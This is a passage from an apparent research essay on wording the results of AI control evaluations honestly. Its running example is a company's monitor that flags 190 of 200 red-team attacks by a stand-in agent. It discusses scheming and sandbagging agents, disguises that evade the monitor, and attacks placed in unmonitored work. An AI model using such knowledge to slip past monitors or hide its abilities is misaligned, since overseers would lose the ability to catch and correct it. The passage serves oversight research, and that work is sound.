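| Add 29 points | 31.7% | 34.9% |

With any of the three margins, the upper end is above the company's limit. But if the company had used as its margin the 0.3 points that extra tokens added on SWE-Bench Pro, the upper end would be 6.0% and the agent would pass. Both gaps come from programming tasks and provide little evidence about getting an attack past a monitor. To set the margin, the company needs evidence from its own kind of evaluation.

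Some of that evidence is already in its results. An attacker skilled enough to complete all ten attempts that the monitor missed would have reached only 5%, with an interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. The whole interval is below 10%, so the company can allow for any shortfall in that skill without estimating it.

Skill at avoiding the monitor has no such ceiling, because a better attacker might also have got some of the 190 flagged attempts through. If it had got two of them through and completed all twelve, the upper end would be just over 10%. The company's decision therefore depends on whether a better attacker could have avoided two more flags in 200 attempts, and it seems very likely that one could.

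To estimate this part of the margin, the company could give its red team a model trained to hide a verified ability to carry out such attacks. If the red team's methods brought out only half of that ability, a factor of two would be a reasonable start. But it would be a minimum if real sandbaggers' abilities are harder to elicit than those of models trained to hold back.

The company could also measure the undetected success rate after a day, a week and a month of red-team work. If the rate is still climbing after a month, the company needs a larger margin. A plateau is encouraging but not conclusive, since McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from the evaluation's restrictions, such as a cap on the number of steps. Running stand-ins of different strengths would also help. If each stronger model beats the monitor more often, the company can extrapolate the trend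 to the agent, as long as the agent isn't much stronger than the strongest stand-in.

### Whether margins are arbitrary

A sceptic could say that all this only disguises a guess. Nobody has measured how far red teams generally fall short against monitors, so the company has to pick a number, and it has an interest in picking one that lets it deploy.

The objection is right that a company that chooses its margin after seeing the results has an incentive to pick one that gives the answer it wants, and it can nearly always find one. It should therefore set the margin, and give its reasons, before the red team starts. But leaving the margin out is also a guess. It is the same as using a factor of exactly 1, which assumes that the red team got the stand-in to do everything the agent could ever do. The experiments with tokens, scaffolds and hidden abilities are strong evidence against that assumption.

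The company can also report the result without choosing a margin, by stating that its conclusion holds only if the agent would succeed less than about 1.7 times as often as the red team. Readers can compare that figure with whatever evidence they have, and they can revise the conclusion after a later experiment on elicitation without anybody repeating the 200 attempts. A conclusion that still held at a factor of ten would be much more convincing than one that fails at 1.7, even if nobody knew the right factor.

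The sceptic's case against a margin is stronger when the red team could be far weaker than the agent. Adaptive and fixed attacks on some defences differed by a factor of about 95, and no company would have proposed a margin that large in advance. If the stand-in for the agent sandbagged on every attempt, it would have no successes, and multiplying zero by any margin gives zero. A margin is reasonable when the red team attacked adaptively, used a stand-in that was trying, and ran out of time or skill. If the attacks weren't adaptive or the stand-in wasn't trying, the company should run a better test before it argues about the size of the margin.

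## Wording a claim that the result supports

If a monitor flags 190 of a red team's 200 attack attempts in a control evaluation, the company that ran it might naturally write that "the monitor catches 95% of attacks". That sentence leaves out the attacker, the tasks, the threshold and the date. Readers will fill in these details themselves, and many will imagine a broader test than the company ran.

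### What developers and researchers write now

In 2026 GovAI reviewed what AI companies had published about tests of the monitors that read their internal agents' transcripts. It found material from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not use this material to judge how well the monitoring worked overall. Anthropic did not describe what happens after the monitor flags a transcript and before a person reads it. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI thinks this is weak evidence because employees may catch only the obvious cases.

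Suppose an agent produces 100 concerning transcripts, 20 of them obvious and 80 subtle. Employees find 10 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 20 obvious transcripts and 16 of the subtle ones. It therefore flags 100% of the transcripts that employees found, but only 36% of all the concerning transcripts.

GovAI recommends that companies report four figures: how much of their agents' output they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks the monitoring system sends to human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble ones a real agent might attempt, because otherwise outsiders can learn very little from the second and third figures.

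An attack has to pass every stage before anybody stops it, so the figures matter together. Suppose the company's monitor flags 190 of the 200 attacks and later filters discard 19 of those, so 171 (85.5%) reach a reviewer. Suppose also that the other stages perform fairly well.

| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all attacks still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The attack happens in work that the company monitors | 90% | 90% |
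| The monitoring system sends it to a reviewer | 85.5% | 77% |
| The reviewer escalates it | 90% | 69% |
| The company acts before the attack does its harm | 80% | 55% |

This company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 95% of the attacks it reads, even though the company stops only 55% of all attacks. The 55% is an average, and an agent that knew which tenth of its work nobody monitored could put every attack there.

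Companies publish new system cards with most major models, so some of these gaps may have narrowed since GovAI's review. OpenAI has at least invited outsiders to test its monitors. A November announcement from the company, quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a recent stress test with METR and a preliminary agreement to do another.

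Academic researchers often leave out the scope of their results too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested, and this seems to be becoming more common. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test.

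Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented case in which researchers test a small, older model without reasoning, tools or web search. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. The description of the tested system has been lost, though nobody has lied. Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that any particular abstract is wrong, since the best models might fail the same test.

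Gringras and Salahshoor also calculate how small limitations can compound. If nine features of a test, such as the model's tools and scaffold, each preserve 95% of what the best system could do, and their effects are independent, the test captures only 63% of it. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting a test's settings, because a reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell whether this has happened.

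These papers measure ability, so generalizing from a weak model usually makes AI look less capable than it is. In a control evaluation, using a weak model to stand in for the scheming agent makes the monitor look better than it is. Both mistakes can lead a reader to underestimate the risk from the next model.

### From a red-team result to a risk estimate

A safety case is one way to present a figure together with the conditions under which it holds. The developer starts with the claim needed for a decision and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The developer must state anything the evidence can't settle as an assumption in the argument.

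*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer's main claim is that the safeguarded assistant does not raise expected harm above a stated threshold. To support it, the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each member gets answered over time. It tests some safeguards separately. For example, a red-teamer whose account would have been banned keeps working, and the developer adds the delay the ban would have caused. It then combines the members' results to estimate the effort needed to get around the safeguards.

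Hours of effort are not yet a risk. Suppose that red-teamers typically need 200 hours, that 500 people a year would try to use the assistant for this harm, that 4% of them would put in the extra 200 hours, and that 1% of those who got the answers would succeed. The expected number of successes is

500 × 4% × 1% = 0.2 a year

Without safeguards, all 500 would get the answers and the figure would be 5. If someone published a trick that cut the effort to 10 hours, and 60% of the 500 would spend that long, the figure would be 3. Clymer and colleagues use whole curves instead of single figures, take some inputs from expert surveys, and subtract the harm that would happen without the assistant.

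The estimate depends on four assumptions about the test. Each is a separate claim in the safety case and has a counterpart for the company's agent.

| Assumption about misuse | Counterpart in a control evaluation | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what real users would ask | The tasks and harmful objectives represent the agent's work and the harm it could do | It chose both in advance and has yet to check the harmful objectives |
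| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | The monitor, threshold and reviewers are the same | It tested the monitor and threshold but not the reviewers |
| Red-teamers are more competent than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and good incentives | The red team is at least as good at attacking as the agent | It has no measurement of the agent's best attacks |
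| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | The stand-in tries its best, and honest test runs resemble real ones | It has tested neither |

The last assumption takes up a single line in the misuse case, where the adversaries are people and the model is their tool. It is much harder to defend when the agent itself may be the adversary. The third assumption is also harder to defend then. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer can easily hire people more skilled than that, but it may not be able to hire anyone more skilled than its agent.

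A control evaluation also has no equivalent of the 500 people or the 4%. Experts can roughly estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how long they would persist, but nobody has comparable data on scheming agents. The company's claim therefore has to stay conditional on the agent attacking.

In Clymer and colleagues' argument, the developer also keeps the red team working after release. It has to show that risk will stay below the threshold for another month, because it expects to need a month to repair a failing safeguard. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in, but the reasoning applies to any safeguard. If a developer responds only when risk reaches the threshold, risk will stay above the threshold until the repair is finished.

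### Inventories, checklists and guidance

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should require a "claim inventory" from authors who make safety claims about advanced models. For each claim, authors would state its scope, the materials needed to check it, and any uncertainty from limited access, later changes to the model, elicitation choices, and differences between the test and deployment.

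The requirement covers claims that a system is safe enough, not figures that only describe a result. "The monitor flagged 190 of 200 attempts" is a description. If a paper's conclusion cites it as a reason to deploy the system, it becomes part of a safety claim and belongs in the inventory. This distinction is sensible because the company's 95% becomes a problem when somebody relies on it for a decision.

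How strong a claim the authors could make would depend on who can examine the evidence.

| Disclosure tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anybody, with enough material to repeat the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
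| Restricted | Nobody outside, although the authors explain why | Context or description, but no claim that a model is safe enough to release |

Under these rules, a company that couldn't show anyone its attack transcripts could still mention the 95% figure, but couldn't use it to justify a release. Reviewers would check that authors had not chosen a tier to avoid scrutiny. The proposal's main limitation is that it applies to conference papers, while companies make many of their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews.

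*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a standard for the companies' own reports on tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three company reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations are hard to follow.

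A reporting standard that grades each item would suit control evaluations, because grades make it easy to see where a report lacks detail. The total score would be a poor guide, though, because some omissions matter far more than others. Suppose a report covered every item on a ten-item checklist except what the attacker knew about the monitor. It would score 90%, but readers still couldn't tell whether a 95% catch rate was impressive.

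Government guidance has mostly dealt with simpler tests. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton researchers note in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Its practices still apply to many agent tests, but they wouldn't help a company describe its attacker.

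### Outsiders inside the company

A checklist can establish that a company described its test, but not that the description is accurate or that the test was any good. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and try to verify or falsify the companies' safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

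1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about it.

Starting from claims is a good approach because the evaluators then know what evidence would count against each one, but the wording of the claims needs as much care as any percentage. A monitor can't establish the third claim as it stands. Suppose the company's reviewers find no real attack among a year's flags. If the agent had made one attempt typical of the red team's, the monitor would have missed it 5% of the time, so the year's record is fairly strong evidence against such an attempt. If the agent had used the disguise that got past the monitor in 8 of 12 attempts, the chance of a miss would have been 67%, so the same record is weak evidence against an attempt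 of that kind. The company can report that it detected no attempts and describe the attacks its monitor is good at catching, but it can't report that there were no attempts.

In November 2026, Apollo Research began to put the idea into practice at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months there. Mowshowitz quotes a description of the pilot that words two of the claims differently. The second now says that evaluations and red teaming "do not elicit subversion", which is an improvement because it describes the tests and leaves the inference about the model as a separate step. The fourth now says that reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable", which is easier to satisfy because the reasoning could be detectable in a company's logs even if nobody read them.

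Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

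Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about the scope of the assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo could assess the first claim for that part of the model's training, but would have little basis for judging the other three.

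Restrictions on publication can narrow a public claim as much as restrictions on access can. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a separate six-week pilot by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Control evaluations often concern agents that a company uses internally, and under similar terms the public could learn nothing about an agent that the company had not released.

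GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and both pilots fall short of this. It also recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Continuous access would be especially useful for assessing a monitor, because the company can change the agent, the threshold or the agent's work the day after an assessment ends.

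### The 95% rewritten

Here is how the company could report its result, with invented details where the example has not supplied them:

> Between November 2 and 20, 2026, version 4 of the company's monitor flagged 190 of 200 attacks, or 95% (95% confidence interval: 91.0% to 97.6%). Five of the ten attacks it missed reached their goal. Three red-teamers spent 150 hours instructing a copy of version 7 of the agent to attack. They did not know how the monitor worked and did not revise their attacks after failures. The tasks came from the company's records for June to August; 90% were code changes and 10% were server work. At the same threshold, the monitor flagged 50 of 1,000 honest runs. The company did not test an attacker who had studied the monitor or waited for a good opportunity. It did not check whether the copy was holding back, or how reviewers respond to flags. This claim expires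 on February 28, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the agent, the monitor, the threshold or the agent's work.

Because the claim includes version numbers, it covers only the system the company tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests have often covered only a model's final version, shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using it internally. A company that used versions 5 and 6 of its agent for months would need separate evidence about them.

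Readers who know where the tasks came from can compare the test with their own work. A team that mostly does server work, for example, will see that only a tenth of the test resembled what it does. The company could also report the results for each kind of work, so that readers could reweight them to match their own mix.

The 150 hours and the red team's ignorance of the monitor indicate how demanding the test was. If the claim omitted them, a reader couldn't distinguish this 95% from the same figure against a far stronger team.

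Any margin for an agent that attacks better than the red team should be stated separately from the confidence interval, with the reasons for its size. Otherwise readers will mistake a judgement for a statistic. If the company wants to cite the 1,000 clean runs as evidence of good behaviour, it should do so in a separate sentence. How strong that claim can be depends on how rare a fault the company has in mind.

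The company can calculate the expiry date. In the example, the interval for the undetected success rate has an upper end of 5.7%, and the company's limit is 10%. If repeated tests with newer models suggest that the upper end is rising by one percentage point a month, it would reach the limit after 4.3 months. If the company needs a month to repair a failing monitor, it should retest within about 3.3 months, by the end of February. Because the rate of increase is an estimate, a cautious company would choose an earlier date. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

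The rewritten claim still mainly describes what happened in November. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent also needs a forecast and a judgement, and each can be wrong for different reasons.

| Statement | Example | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor flagged 190 of the red team's 200 attacks | A mistake in running or counting the test |
| Forecast | The monitor would miss about 2% to 9% of attacks by an agent with the red team's skill and knowledge, on the same mix of work | A difference between the test and deployment |
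| Judgement | The monitor is good enough for the agent to make code changes | A wrong forecast, or a wrong view of how much risk is acceptable |

"The monitor catches 95% of attacks" reports a past result in the present tense, so it sounds like a forecast, and readers then use it as a judgement. If the company states the result, the forecast and the judgement in separate sentences, a critic can accept the result and still dispute the forecast, and both sides will know what they disagree about.

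### Whether a narrow claim helps anybody decide

A manager has to approve or refuse the deployment, and a regulator may face a similar choice. Neither will welcome a paragraph of conditions, and they can fairly object if the company reports only past results. The company also has to make a forecast and defend its assumptions, because even a perfect description of 200 past attempts doesn't establish what will happen next month.

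But the conditions often contain what the manager needs. Suppose the agent attacks again and again, and each attempt independently has a 95% chance of a flag, a 2.5% chance of undetected success and a 2.5% chance of failing unnoticed. If the company shuts the agent down at the first flag, the chance that an undetected success comes first is

2.5 / (2.5 + 95) ≈ 2.6%

If reviewers dismiss the flags and the agent makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one undetected success is about 92%. The monitor catches 95% of attacks in both cases, so the manager's decision should depend heavily on what the reviewers do. The rewritten claim includes the warning that the company has not tested how the reviewers respond to flags.

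A manager can also change the deployment to fit the evidence. If the company has a solid result for code changes but only 20 attempts on server work, it can let the agent make code changes and wait for more tests before allowing server work. The agent will be less useful in the meantime, but the manager can see what the restriction achieves, which would not have been clear from the 95% alone.

### Whether caveats turn into boilerplate

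People soon stop reading warnings that appear in every report. "Results may not generalise to all settings" is true of every test, and a company would write it whether its monitor was excellent or useless, so readers can't use it to judge the monitor.

A useful caveat gives a condition and a consequence. The company could write that its monitor caught only 4 of 12 attacks that used one kind of disguise, so an attacker who relied on that disguise might evade the monitor most of the time. This caveat depends on the company's own results, so no other company could copy it. An expiry date is also hard to ignore if the company has agreed to retest or withdraw the claim on that day.

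People will still be tempted to paste last year's text into standard forms, and a checklist that gives credit for including a caveat may encourage this. Outside evaluators can do more about it than the form's designers, because they can ask which test supports each sentence. For now, missing information seems to be the bigger problem. Fewer than a fifth of papers give the date of their tests, so even a standard sentence that includes the date would be an improvement.

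### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Some details of a control evaluation are dangerous to publish. A successful attack may work against other companies' monitors, and a future model may learn about it from its training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and do not ask anyone to publish dangerous material.

Most of the rewritten claim would be of little use to an attacker, because it consists of dates, counts, hours and version numbers, with no instructions to the monitor and no attack. The list of untested conditions is more sensitive, because an agent that learned of a gap could exploit it. The company could give the full list to confidential reviewers and publish only that the list exists and that the reviewers have read it. It would then have to use the weaker wording of the controlled tier.

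Secrecy can also hide a weakness from the people who rely on the monitor. If an agent could defeat the monitor just by learning its threshold, the 95% depends on keeping that threshold secret. Whoever approves the deployment needs to know this, though the public may not need to know the threshold itself.

Cases are harder when a company publishes a great deal but withholds the part that matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction. Under the proposed tiers, it could keep the redactions, but it would have to show the missing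 material to confidential reviewers or make a weaker claim.
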